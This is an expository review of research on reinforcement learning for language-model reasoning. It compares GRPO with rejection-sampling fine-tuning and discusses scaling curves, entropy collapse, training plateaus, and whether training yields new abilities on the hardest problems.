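In a second experiment, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false inputs through logic gates. They first taught the model by imitation to remove one gate at a time, then applied GRPO with a budget of 128 tokens. They tested it on 40 new circuits at each of four difficulty levels where removing one gate at a time would not fit in that budget. The GRPO model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at the four levels within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts.

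All of GRPO's solutions to these circuits used valid steps. Two shortcuts that training had required worked in all 42 test cases where they applied, and a related shortcut that training had not required worked in 7 of 9. A structurally different shortcut did not appear in any of the 11 cases where it could have been used. The experiment supports the claim that GRPO can build valid shortcuts in a larger model, but it did not include an RFT run, so it doesn't show that RFT would have failed to do so.

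### How GRPO filters out a faulty step

Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by looking at one feature of a rollout, such as a particular faulty step. Suppose n of the G rollouts in a group are correct. GRPO's advantage is then √((G − n)/n) for each correct rollout and −√(n/(G − n)) for each wrong one. If the feature appears in a correct rollouts and b wrong ones, adding up the advantages gives

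a√((G − n)/n) − b√(n/(G − n)) = √(n(G − n)) × [ a/n − b/(G − n) ].

The factor in front of the bracket is positive whenever the group contains both successes and failures, so the sign depends on whether the feature's share is larger among successes or among failures. The formula leaves out the limit on the ratio, the drift penalty and differences between tokens, so it gives the direction of the push but not its exact size.

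If a group of 16 rollouts has 4 successes, and a faulty step appears in 2 of the successes and 9 of the 12 failures, the bracket is 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25 and the whole expression is about −1.7, so GRPO makes the step less likely. RFT trains on all four correct rollouts, including the two with the faulty step.

This example exaggerates the contrast between the methods, though. The faulty step appears in 11 of the 16 rollouts, or 69 percent, but in only 50 percent of those that RFT copies. If the model learned to match the correct rollouts exactly, the step would become less common under RFT as well. So would any other feature that is more common in failures than in successes, because its share among all rollouts lies between its shares in the two groups. Abdulsalam and colleagues prove that with unlimited fresh rollouts and very small updates, RFT moves the model in the same direction as basic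 reinforcement learning, which helps explain why RFT starts so well.

The methods give different results because real samples are small. With four rollouts, a difficult problem may produce only one success. If that success contains a faulty step, so does RFT's only example for the problem. If the three failures contain the same step, GRPO's bracket is 1 − 1 = 0, so the step becomes neither more nor less likely. GRPO's comparison is also noisy with so few rollouts, but it cancels some of the chance features that RFT copies. Over thousands of updates, copying those features could spread faulty steps and make the model's solutions more alike.

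### Variety or selection

Xiong and colleagues argue that wrong answers preserve variety, and that without them a model soon stops producing new solutions to learn from. Abdulsalam and colleagues argue that RFT already explores enough and that wrong answers make selection stricter. Sampling RFT's rollouts in a more varied way should help if variety is the problem, but if selection is the problem, it would mostly give RFT more faulty steps to copy.

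The evidence so far doesn't show which explanation is right. The number of unusual steps doesn't measure variety, since a model can repeat the same few invalid shortcuts with very low entropy. The artificial language may also overstate the selection problem, because its verifier rewards invalid steps as long as they connect. In mathematics, an invalid step more often leads to a wrong answer, which RFT discards. Learning only from failures, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, both preserves variety and discourages errors, so either explanation could account for its success.

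A useful experiment would keep RFT's entropy at GRPO's level throughout training. If RFT still plateaued, a lack of variety could not be the main cause. Xiong and colleagues partially tested this by trying a higher limit, but they did not track faulty steps. Rewarding high entropy would be a cruder way to maintain it. Zhu and colleagues show that, unlike penalising mistakes, such a bonus does not preserve the model's existing preferences. If three tokens had probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 percent, the bonus would mainly raise the 10 percent token, whereas penalising the most likely token would mainly raise the 40 percent one.

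The opposite experiment would improve selection without trying to preserve variety. In the artificial language, a program could discard every rollout that reaches a correct answer but contains an invalid step before RFT trains on the rest. If RFT then matched GRPO even as RFT's entropy fell, selection would be the better explanation. The filter would remove some of RFT's few successes on the hardest problems, so a fair test would need extra rollouts to replace them.

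## How long online reinforcement learning keeps improving

GRPO kept improving for longer than RFT in the direct comparisons, and it was still improving when training ended in the artificial-language experiment. Testing how long ordinary reasoning models keep improving this way takes hundreds or thousands of updates on fresh rollouts. The STILL-2 group could not afford such a run in 2024, but it and several better-funded groups have since published results from such runs.

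### STILL-3

For the third report of the STILL project, published in March 2025, Chen and colleagues started from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, which Alibaba had not yet tuned to follow instructions, and collected 90,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. Each update used 16 fresh rollouts on each of 128 problems, with no penalty for drifting from a reference model. The base model at first produced long stretches of repetition, so the group limited responses to 8,000 tokens and gradually raised the limit to 20,000.

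Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 2.1 to 37.1 percent, and rollouts grew steadily from about 500 tokens. The accuracy gain equals more than ten of the 30 problems, well beyond the noise that makes the STILL-2 scores hard to interpret. Accuracy was still rising when training stopped. However, the group limited its experiments to several hundred updates and had removed every problem that a 7-billion-parameter model never solved. The run therefore provides little evidence about very long training or the hardest problems.

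A smaller model in the same report, Qwen2.5-7B, did worse. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fluctuated after several hundred updates and never passed 30 percent. The same model reached 33.3 percent by imitating 50,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Chen and colleagues suspect that the smaller base model was too weak at reasoning and exploration. Its entropy also fell quickly, and a bonus for high entropy was hard to tune because a small bonus only delayed the fall and a large one destabilised training. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 gave higher rewards early on, but 1.2 gave better results later.

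Online training also helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, raising its AIME score from 28.7 to 39.3 percent. However, adding a standard instruction to reason step by step lowered the score to 33.3 percent, erasing more than half of the gain.

### ProRL and BroRL

ProRL, a 2025 project at NVIDIA, trained a model of the same size for much longer. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report that the original run took about 2,000 updates and 16,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). A second version reached 3,000 updates. ProRL's tasks covered mathematics, code, science, instruction following and puzzles from a collection called Reasoning Gym.

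ProRL periodically replaced the reference model with the current model, because the penalty for drifting from a fixed reference would increasingly hold back a run this long. ProRL's most contested claim is that long training produces solution strategies beyond the starting model's abilities, including on tasks where that model almost always fails.

By 3,000 updates, progress had nearly stopped. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training from that point in two runs on the same hardware, one with ProRL's 16 rollouts per problem and the other with 512.

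| Rollouts per problem | Further updates | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | – | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 | 225 | 56 | 62.1 | 52.3 | 62.1 |
| 16 | 535 | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 | 107 | 98 | 62.6 | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| 512 | 134 | 123 | 62.9 | 53.5 | 62.8 |
| 512 | 191 | 174 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

The run with 512 rollouts was still improving on all three measures when it ended, while the other had stalled on two. But the differences are small. At equal training time, the 512-rollout run scored 0.33 percentage points higher in pass@1 across more than 10,000 test problems. That gap is nearly five times its standard error, so the choice of test problems probably doesn't explain it, but the standard error leaves out variation between training runs. The 512-rollout run also used fewer problems per update and a higher learning rate,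 which controls how far each update moves the model, and either could have contributed to the gap.

Liu and colleagues explain the benefit with a simplified model in which each rollout is a single token. An update raises the probability of correct sampled tokens and lowers that of wrong ones. Because probabilities must sum to 1, unsampled tokens also shift, and a correct one can become less likely. A token with a 1 percent probability is missing from 85 percent of samples of size 16 but from only 0.6 percent of samples of size 512, so larger samples help protect rare correct answers. Real rollouts have thousands of tokens, so the argument explains why more rollouts might help but not how many a model needs. On a few benchmarks neither run improved consistently, and Liu and colleagues suggest that even 512 rollouts may be too few for some harder problems.

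A larger experiment in 2026 complicates that suggestion. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, spent about 120,000 GPU-hours on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, trying between 8 and 2,048 rollouts per problem. They measured the budget in total rollouts:

C = problems per update × rollouts per problem × number of updates.

Small groups of rollouts gave the fastest early progress but levelled off sooner, and larger groups then overtook them. On problems that the main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved 30 to 60 percent of the time, the best group size grew with the budget up to 512, and increasing it to 2,048 gave no further gain. On problems the model solved at most once in 16 attempts, the best group size stopped growing earlier, and groups of 512 gave a lower final score than smaller groups. Large groups used much of the budget on problems where every rollout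 failed, which left fewer updates for problems the model could learn from.

The number of training problems mattered too. With 6,000 problems, performance improved up to 512 rollouts per problem, but with 500 it peaked at 256, and the model overfitted beyond that. More rollouts can restart a stalled run, as in *BroRL*, but they can't indefinitely make up for a small or unsuitable set of problems.

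### Fitting a curve to a training run

Khatri and colleagues tried to predict where a run will level off before it gets there. They fit accuracy on held-out problems to an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

C is the computing time used so far and R₀ is the accuracy at the start. A is the ceiling, the accuracy the run would approach with unlimited time. C_mid is the time at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises around that point. Suppose R₀ is 0.30, A is 0.60 and C_mid is 4,000 GPU-hours. Accuracy at 4,000 hours is 0.45 for any value of B. At 16,000 hours it is 0.54 if B is 1, and 0.58 if B is 2. A higher B gets the model close to the ceiling sooner but does not raise the ceiling.

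The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model learning mathematics. Its longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 updates. A curve fitted to the first half predicted the second half closely, and held-out accuracy kept rising, though ever more slowly. Shorter runs tested individual design choices:

| Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Higher numerical precision in the final layer | ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
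| CISPO or GSPO loss in place of DAPO's | higher ceiling |
| Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | higher ceiling, slower start |
| More problems per update | higher ceiling, slower start |
| Larger model | higher ceiling |
| Generating rollouts continuously during training | similar ceiling, reached sooner |
| Different ways of scaling advantages | little difference |
| 8 to 32 rollouts per problem, same total per update | little difference |

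CISPO and GSPO are reinforcement learning losses that handle the ratio between a token's current and earlier probability differently from DAPO. The precision change matters because separate programs generate the rollouts and update the model, and small rounding differences between the programs distort this ratio.

Three repeated runs gave an error margin of about 0.02 for the ceiling, so the effect of precision is clearly real, but it depended on the rest of the method. Khatri and colleagues combined the best settings into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid one choice at a time. Most of the resulting runs had similar ceilings and differed mainly in how quickly they approached them. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), a survey, classes precision and the choice of loss as matters of efficiency, and attributes the ceiling to factors such as the data, the verifier and the model's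 architecture. This classification fits the ScaleRL runs better than it fits the individual tests. Whether a design choice raises the ceiling or helps a run reach it faster is evidently not fixed.

The ceiling, A, is also hard to estimate. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) argues that shorter runs cannot identify it reliably because the curve flattens only after very long training. For example, a curve with a ceiling of 0.80, C_mid of about 11,200 and B of about 0.83 stays within 0.3 percentage points of the curve above with a ceiling of 0.60 and B equal to 1 between 1,000 and 4,000 GPU-hours. At 8,000 hours the gap is still only 1.6 points, within the error margin that Khatri and colleagues report for the ceiling. A successful forecast over one doubling of compute is therefore useful for planning a run, but it's weak evidence about where progress ends. The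 formula also assumes a ceiling, so a good fit does not establish that one exists below 100 percent.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler one in which accuracy rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO, fitted both curves to the first 200 updates, and then kept training until update 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Both curves fitted the first 200 updates almost perfectly. After that, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the steady rise, while a run that added 5,000 coding problems levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Predictions were more reliable for mathematics than for coding and planning tests. Both runs used the same starting model and algorithm, so a modest change in the training problems may have been enough to alter the shape of the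 curve, but with only one run of each kind, the difference could also be due to chance.

### What entropy predicts

Khatri and colleagues predict accuracy from compute. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, predict it from the variety left in the model's output. They trained 11 open models from four families with three reinforcement learning algorithms and no drift penalty. Entropy fell towards zero as accuracy rose, following

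R = −a × e^H + b,

where R is accuracy, H is entropy, and a and b are constants estimated from the run. When entropy reaches zero, e^H equals 1, and accuracy can rise no further than b − a.

Suppose a is 0.4, b is 0.9 and entropy starts at 0.5. Accuracy then starts at 0.24, and its predicted limit is 0.50. If entropy falls by 73 percent, accuracy reaches 0.44, so the model has made 78 percent of its possible gain. Similarly, Cui and colleagues found that in the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73 percent and the models made 76 percent of their eventual gain. On this account, gains slowed over the rest of training because the models had little entropy left to lose.

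*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) describes how learning could stop without some control on entropy, because the updates become too small to change the model much.

The limit applies to training that does nothing to keep entropy from falling. Cui and colleagues developed two methods that slow the fall, and verl's *Recipe*, a guide to running them in a popular training library, reports average improvements over GRPO of 2.0 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 percent for a 32-billion-parameter one. Since the limit changes with the training method, it can't be a fixed property of the model. Khatri and colleagues also used an adjustment meant to prevent entropy collapse, and their longest run kept improving for thousands of updates.

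The formula also doesn't prove that falling entropy causes the plateau. A model that learns to solve its training problems reliably will become more certain of its answers, so entropy would fall even if something else caused the plateau. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites studies in which deliberately reducing entropy improved accuracy. The effect of adding entropy also depends on how hard the problems are. In the *IsoCompute* experiments, an entropy bonus combined with a drift penalty prevented early collapse on the easier problems but destabilised training on the harder ones.

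### Plateaus caused by training settings

A training curve can flatten just because the learning rate has fallen. Many runs use cosine decay, which lowers the rate along half a cosine wave until it is close to zero. If the rate decays all the way to zero, it is about 2.4 percent of its peak when the run is 90 percent complete. The model then barely changes, even if it could still learn more.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, found an apparent plateau of this kind while training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They restarted from the plateau with a constant learning rate and trained for another 2,000 updates. Accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408 when correct answers counted in any format. Under a strict rule that also required the answer to be in the right wrapper, it rose from 0.050 to 0.408, because the model learned to use the wrapper almost every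 time. Formatting therefore explains most of the strict improvement, but not the gain of about 11 points under the lenient rule.

The starting point of this comparison is unclear. The results table labels the 0.300 score "base", and the low rate of correct formatting is closer to the untrained model's than to a trained model's. This may not matter much for the lenient score, since the first run's final model scored 0.308 in another of the paper's tests. The figures are consistent with a test of only 120 problems, which would make the gain 13 problems. By Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons, that is roughly two and a half times its standard error. The experiment is good evidence that this plateau was not the model's limit, but it covers only one small model.

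Numerical precision can create a similar illusion. In Khatri and colleagues' test, the curve fitted without the change to the final layer gave an estimated ceiling of 0.52, which a researcher could easily have mistaken for the limit of the model or the data. In their runs with small batches, accuracy stalled on outside benchmarks but kept rising on held-out problems from the training collection, so whether such a run has reached a plateau depends on which test is used.

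These cases also affect the interpretation of *BroRL*, which concludes that too few rollouts caused ProRL's plateau. Its successful run used a higher learning rate as well as more rollouts, so a control run with 16 rollouts and the higher rate would help to separate the two explanations.

### Comparing online and offline training at equal cost

According to Liu and colleagues, generating rollouts is the main bottleneck in reinforcement learning on long solutions. They report that ProRL's settings produced 36.5 rollouts per second. At that speed, the 10.4 million rollouts in its 134-hour extension would take about 79 hours, or 59 percent of the total. Generating 512 rollouts per problem used the hardware more efficiently, raising the rate to 72.4 per second. A larger share of those rollouts was also useful, with 62 percent coming from problems that had both right and wrong answers, compared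 with 41 percent for ProRL.

Offline training generates rollouts only once per stored batch. Suppose an online run takes 60 hours to generate rollouts and 40 hours to update the model. An offline run that makes the same number of updates on a single stored batch might need only 5 hours of generation, for a total of 45. Comparing the two after the same number of updates gives the online run more than twice the computing time. With equal computing time, the offline run would have another 55 hours for more rollouts, rounds or problems.

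A fair comparison would use the same model, problems and verifier for both methods and tune them equally well. It would also count all the resources each method uses, including idle hardware. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go* (2026) treats the number and length of rollouts, the number of updates and the number of trainable parameters as competing uses of one budget, and includes the compute used to score answers. Counting only rollouts, as in the *IsoCompute* experiments, makes planning easier but misses the extra compute that longer solutions need. A fair comparison would also cover more than one budget, because Khatri and colleagues found that methods that look better in short runs can fall behind in long ones.

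Existing comparisons meet some of these conditions. Oh and colleagues' offline method and Tu and colleagues' rounds of DPO both matched online runs that used considerably more compute. Offline training can therefore reach a particular score with less compute, but these results do not show what the offline methods would have achieved with as much compute as the online runs, or whether the online runs would have surpassed them with more time. The *IsoCompute* and ScaleRL experiments control compute much more carefully, but they compare only different forms of online training.

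The largest AI companies have scaled up reinforcement learning far beyond most of these experiments. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in training compute for this stage between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and a similar jump between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Cheng and colleagues note in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that Meta has reported that the training scores of its Muse Spark model rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of updates. Frontier models improved greatly through 2026, so the plateaus in small open models did not mark a general limit on progress. But the companies do not disclose their full recipes, and successive models can also differ in size, original training data and problem sets, so it is unclear how much of their progress came from longer online training, or from exploring hard problems in particular.

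## Whether the gains reach the hardest problems

A model's average accuracy can rise throughout a long run while its hardest problems stay unsolved. Noukhovitch (2026), in *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, found this when training Olmo 3 7B, an open base model, with online reinforcement learning and testing it on AIME 2025. Noukhovitch sorted the 30 test problems by the model's success rate before training. The hard group contained the problems the model failed in all 32 rollouts. Noukhovitch split the rest into two equal groups, with average success rates of 3.8 and 22.7 percent.

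Most of the improvement came from the easiest group of problems, which the model went from solving sometimes to solving most of the time. The hard group barely improved, and at the end the model still failed all 32 rollouts on most of its problems. Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew Effect, after the biblical line about giving more to those who already have, and proposes a method called Never Give Up to counter it.

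Part of the gap comes from measuring progress in percentage points. Suppose training multiplied the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by 7.4 on every problem. A success rate of 22.7 percent would rise to 68 percent, and one of 3.8 percent would rise to 23 percent. A rate of 0.1 percent would reach only 0.7 percent, and a set of 32 rollouts would still contain no successes about 80 percent of the time. The model may therefore have improved on problems in the hard group without the results showing it. With a longer run, it might eventually solve those problems, but more training would not help with problems on which it had made no progress.

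### More reliable solutions or new ones

The best-known case that training adds no new abilities comes from Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared trained models with their base models as they increased k, the number of rollouts per problem. The trained models had higher pass@1, but the base models had higher pass@k once k reached the hundreds. According to *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), problems that only the trained model solved made up 0 to 1 percent of AIME 2024 and MATH500, with k up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes the model better at producing solutions it could already find, an effect often called sharpening. Zhu and colleagues' GRPO run had a similar crossover, with higher pass@1 than the starting model but slightly lower pass@256.

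*The Invisible Leash* (2025), by Wu, Xuan and colleagues, offers a theoretical reason based on a model's support, the set of texts to which it gives a probability above zero. In online training, the average update is

sum over all texts y of P(y | x) × A(y) × (the direction that makes y more probable),

where A is the advantage. If P(y | x) is zero, the term for y vanishes, however good the solution is. Language models almost never give a text a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the argument concerns solutions too improbable to appear in any affordable number of rollouts. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model takes each correct step with a probability of 10 percent. The whole solution then has a probability of one in 10 billion. Even if all 10.4 million rollouts in ProRL's 134-hour extension had gone to this one problem, the chance of a single success would have been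 about one in a thousand.

The same example shows how a model could escape this limit. Easier problems may use the same steps, and practice on them could raise the probability of each step to 80 percent. The full solution would then appear in 11 percent of rollouts, although the model had never produced it. The support argument holds for a single update, but over many updates, what a network learns on one problem carries over to others because they share its parameters. Something like this probably happened in the artificial language of Abdulsalam and colleagues, where a model trained with GRPO solved problems that the starting model had failed in all 1,024 rollouts. ProRL reports a similar expansion after long training.

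*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes another way the crossover could mislead. On coding problems that a model could not solve before, performance stayed flat for a long time and then rose suddenly, in some cases after hundreds or thousands of updates per problem. Each hard problem in a large mixed collection gets far less practice than that, so a short run could look like sharpening even if the model would have learned the problems with more practice. However, code offers more detailed feedback than a mathematics answer, and the method used that feedback in a warm-up stage, so the result doesn't show that a right-or-wrong mark would have been enough.

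Common tests are also poorly suited to settling the dispute. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) point out in *MATH-Beyond* that many base models already solve nearly all of MATH-500 and AIME 2024 within 1,024 rollouts. They take this as a sign that current training mostly sharpens what base models can already do. But it also means that these tests contain almost no problems that only a trained model could solve, so the team built its own benchmark.

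Lucky guesses are another problem at large k. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time. A base model's success at pass@1024 is therefore weak evidence that it can solve a problem, unless someone checks the reasoning.

Yue and colleagues' conclusion applies only to reinforcement learning without imitation. In a LessWrong thread on their paper, one commenter notes that companies' reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, often combine the two. For DeepSeek-R1, a fair comparison would be between its base model and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a weaker version trained without the imitation stages. Strong results from commercial models therefore do not refute the conclusion.

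### Why problems near 50 percent teach the most

The hard group's slow progress is roughly what the mathematics of the update predicts. Suppose success on a problem depends on one internal score z, with p = σ(z), and take the advantage to be the reward minus p. A rollout succeeds with probability p. Its advantage is then 1 − p, and raising z by a small amount raises the log-probability of success by 1 − p times that amount. For a failure, which has probability 1 − p, both of these factors are −p. The average push on z is

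p(1 − p)(1 − p) + (1 − p)(−p)(−p) = p(1 − p).

If p is the model's success rate on a problem, the push is p(1 − p), which is half the chance that two rollouts on that problem get different marks. The push is therefore strongest at a success rate of 50 percent and disappears at 0 and 100 percent. GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which for large groups changes the push to √(p(1 − p)).

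| Success rate | Push relative to 50 percent | With GRPO's division |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| 10 percent | 36 percent | 60 percent |
| 1 percent | 4 percent | 20 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 0.4 percent | 6 percent |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The effect on accuracy is even more uneven, because the same change in z moves p less when p is close to 0 or 1. Dividing by the standard deviation helps with rarely solved problems but does nothing for those with no success. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented* (2025) draws a parallel with the education theory that people learn best from tasks just within their reach. Even on an ideal problem, though, a model learns little per attempt. A pass-or-fail mark on a task it completes half the time carries at most one bit of information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier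 Models* estimates that a single attempt at a task at the edge of a frontier model's ability could take more than a million tokens.

Several groups have built methods for problems at the bottom of the table, including those in *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) and *POPE* (2026). *POPE* describes a feedback loop in which the model keeps sharpening on easy problems and stops learning on hard ones.

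*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested how many successes a model needs in order to learn, using 210 reinforcement learning runs in which it could learn to apply up to nine rules. The number of groups containing at least one success was the best predictor of whether learning took off, ahead of the total number of rollouts and the number of different problems. Learning took off in one of ten runs when the model saw 400 problems once each, and in all ten when it saw the same problems eight times each. A skill that seemed beyond the model's reach thus needed only more practice on the same problems, which strengthens the suspicion that some reported limits come from runs that ended too early.

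### Finishing, reliability and reach

Yang measured how much of the gain in published models comes from newly solved problems. The study compares each of 20 models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the model from which its reinforcement learning began. All the starting models could already reason at length, a case Yue and colleagues had left open. Yang took eight rollouts per problem on physics and mathematics tests, under various token limits.

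The token limit matters because a rollout that runs out of tokens scores zero even if its reasoning is sound. Yang therefore splits the change in pass@1 into three parts. Finishing is the gain from answering within the limit more often, and reliability is the gain from finished answers being right more often. Reach is the gain on problems where the starting model finished all eight rollouts and got every one wrong. To allow for chance, Yang subtracts from this gain the starting model's score on problems that the trained model got wrong in all eight rollouts.

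Suppose a starting model finishes 80 percent of its rollouts and gets 60 percent of those right, for a score of 48 percent. After training, it finishes 95 percent and gets 64 percent of those right, for a score of 60.8 percent. Leaving reach aside, finishing accounts for 9.6 points of the gain (0.15 × 0.64) and reliability for 3.2 points (0.80 × 0.04). Most of this gain would disappear if the starting model had more tokens.

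Short token limits had this effect in practice. At 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82 percent of the changes. Yang then selected problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher than the starting models at 4,000 tokens. At that limit, the trained models scored 68 percent on these problems and the starting models scored 44 percent, but the starting models reached 80 percent when given 64,000 tokens.

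Sixteen of the 20 models trained with limits that their starting models rarely hit. On physics, those 16 gained an average of 3.2 points from reliability and 0.2 from finishing. Across all 20 models, the gain from reach averaged 0.3 points and did not exceed 2.1 points for any model on any of the four test sets.

With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the 18 smaller trained models solved 392 physics problems that their starting models missed (counting a problem once for each model), while the starting models solved 457 that the trained ones missed. Many of these differences were luck. Yang drew more rollouts and read the solutions for 144 cases in which only the trained model had succeeded, and the difference held up in just five. In a separate check, language models looked for the step that made a trained model's solution right where the starting model usually failed. They found 26 such steps, all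 of which also appeared in the starting model's rollouts. In 17 cases, the starting model's wrong solutions also mentioned the step but failed to carry it through.

This is strong evidence that reliability accounts for most of the gain in these models, but weaker evidence about the hardest problems, because the main physics set includes only problems that another 8-billion-parameter model could sometimes solve. On 671 physics problems without that filter, reach was still between −0.6 and 1.8 points. But a small reach in points could be a sizeable share of the few problems that a starting model never solves. The definition of reach also excludes problems that the starting model never got right if it left any rollouts unfinished. Counting those problems as unsolved raises the reach of ProRL's second version to 6.7 points, so ProRL's claim of new abilities depends partly on whether running out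 of tokens counts as failing a problem.

Yang also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems that it almost never solved, and gave it the physical setup of those problems in five different ways. This help changed the model during training, but Yang could not show that it improved results on held-out problems more than plain reinforcement learning did. Training raised the success rate on a problem only after the model had produced a correct rollout for it. The experiment was small, and a longer one might have had broader effects.

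### Training only on hard problems

Mixed training sets give hard problems little influence, so one remedy is to leave out the easy ones. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They removed the MATH training problems the model still couldn't solve after training, divided the rest by the model's accuracy, and ran GRPO separately on each group. The hard group therefore contains difficult problems the model could learn from. The table gives pass@128 after 512 updates.

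| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on hard problems avoided most of the loss in pass@128 seen in the other two runs. It beat the easy-only run by 2 to 4 points on all three tests. Compared with the starting model, it scored 1.1 and 0.2 points higher on two tests and 0.9 points lower on the third, all differences small enough to be noise. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports a similar benefit from focusing on problems the model rarely solves.

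Nguyen and colleagues then extended the hard-only run to 2,048 updates. Pass@128 rose steadily on the problems that the starting model had never solved, but fell over all test problems. Average accuracy also fell, because the model gradually forgot how to solve easy problems. The test average therefore hid progress on hard problems, the reverse of what happened in Noukhovitch's run. Some of the rise could be chance, since any model will solve a few such problems when sampled again. But chance applied equally to the run on the full training set, which did not improve in the same way.

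They attribute the pattern to primacy bias, a network's tendency to keep relying on what it learned first. To test this, they trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others, and then applied GRPO. The classifier's pass@k shrank when GRPO used easy or evenly mixed examples. When GRPO used rare digits, pass@k rose at first and later fell as the classifier forgot the common ones. Pass@k did not shrink this way in a network that started GRPO from random parameters.

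A simple linear extrapolation from the starting model closely predicted the outputs of four language models trained with reinforcement learning, with a divergence between 0.04 and 0.13 (zero would be a perfect match). For two models trained by imitation, the divergence was 12.7 and 17.9. The models trained with reinforcement learning evidently changed much less. It is less clear that this is why they learned little from hard problems, since the imitation runs used different data and had a teacher's solutions to copy.

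If this account is right, it could explain why the literature is so divided. A model has few abilities to lose on unfamiliar puzzles, so long training expands the range of problems it can solve. In mathematics, it already solves many of the test problems, and forgetting how to solve some of them can cancel out the gains from solving new ones.

*Select and Improve* (2026) separates learning to choose a strategy from getting better at using it, in a more controlled setting. Models first learned by imitation to solve arithmetic problems with two to five steps, using a forward strategy, a backward strategy or both. Further reinforcement learning on equally short problems improved results on problems of six to nine steps only for the models that knew both strategies, because they learned which one suited each problem. The strategies themselves improved only when training included the longer problems.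 Training on easy problems can therefore raise scores on a harder test without improving any of the model's strategies.

Harder problems sometimes gain more from training than easier ones. *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026) studied models that write code for digital circuits. Among 156 test problems, those that a model had solved less than 20 percent of the time improved the most. But a success rate just under 20 percent is high enough for regular learning, since it gives nearly two thirds of the maximum training signal. Ten problems were never solved, before or after training, in either of two experiments.

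### How many failures make a problem unsolvable

All these findings depend on how researchers decide that a problem is hard. Chen and colleagues (2026) identified problems that a model occasionally solved during training but barely improved on, and called them unlearnable. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the claim by training Qwen2.5-0.5B five times on 1,023 MATH problems.

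The problems labelled unlearnable did improve, but more slowly than the others. Their average reward rose by 0.04 per 100 updates, compared with 0.11 for problems labelled learnable and 0.38 for easy ones. The list of slow problems also changed with the selection rule. The original rule selected problems with a success rate of 10 percent or less but dropped any that earned no reward in at least one of the five runs, which left 74. When Chakma and colleagues dropped only those with no reward in all five runs, 228 remained.

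Chance explains most of the disagreement between runs. A model with a true success rate of 12 percent on a problem fails eight rollouts in a row 36 percent of the time, which would put the problem below the 10 percent threshold. Chakma and colleagues measured agreement between two lists as the number of problems on both divided by the number on either. Agreement was 0.63 to 0.73 with 8 to 16 rollouts per problem, and they project that reaching 0.90 would take 242 rollouts per problem. They also checked 218 problems that had earned no reward in at least one training run, and the model solved 116 of them at least once in 128 later rollouts.

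Noukhovitch's threshold of 32 failures is stricter than most, but it can still include problems that the model sometimes solves. A problem with a success rate of 3.8 percent, the average in the middle group, would fail all 32 rollouts 29 percent of the time. Chance is a weaker explanation for the problems that still had no success after training, because a problem that stayed at that rate would fail both sets of 32 rollouts only about 8 percent of the time.

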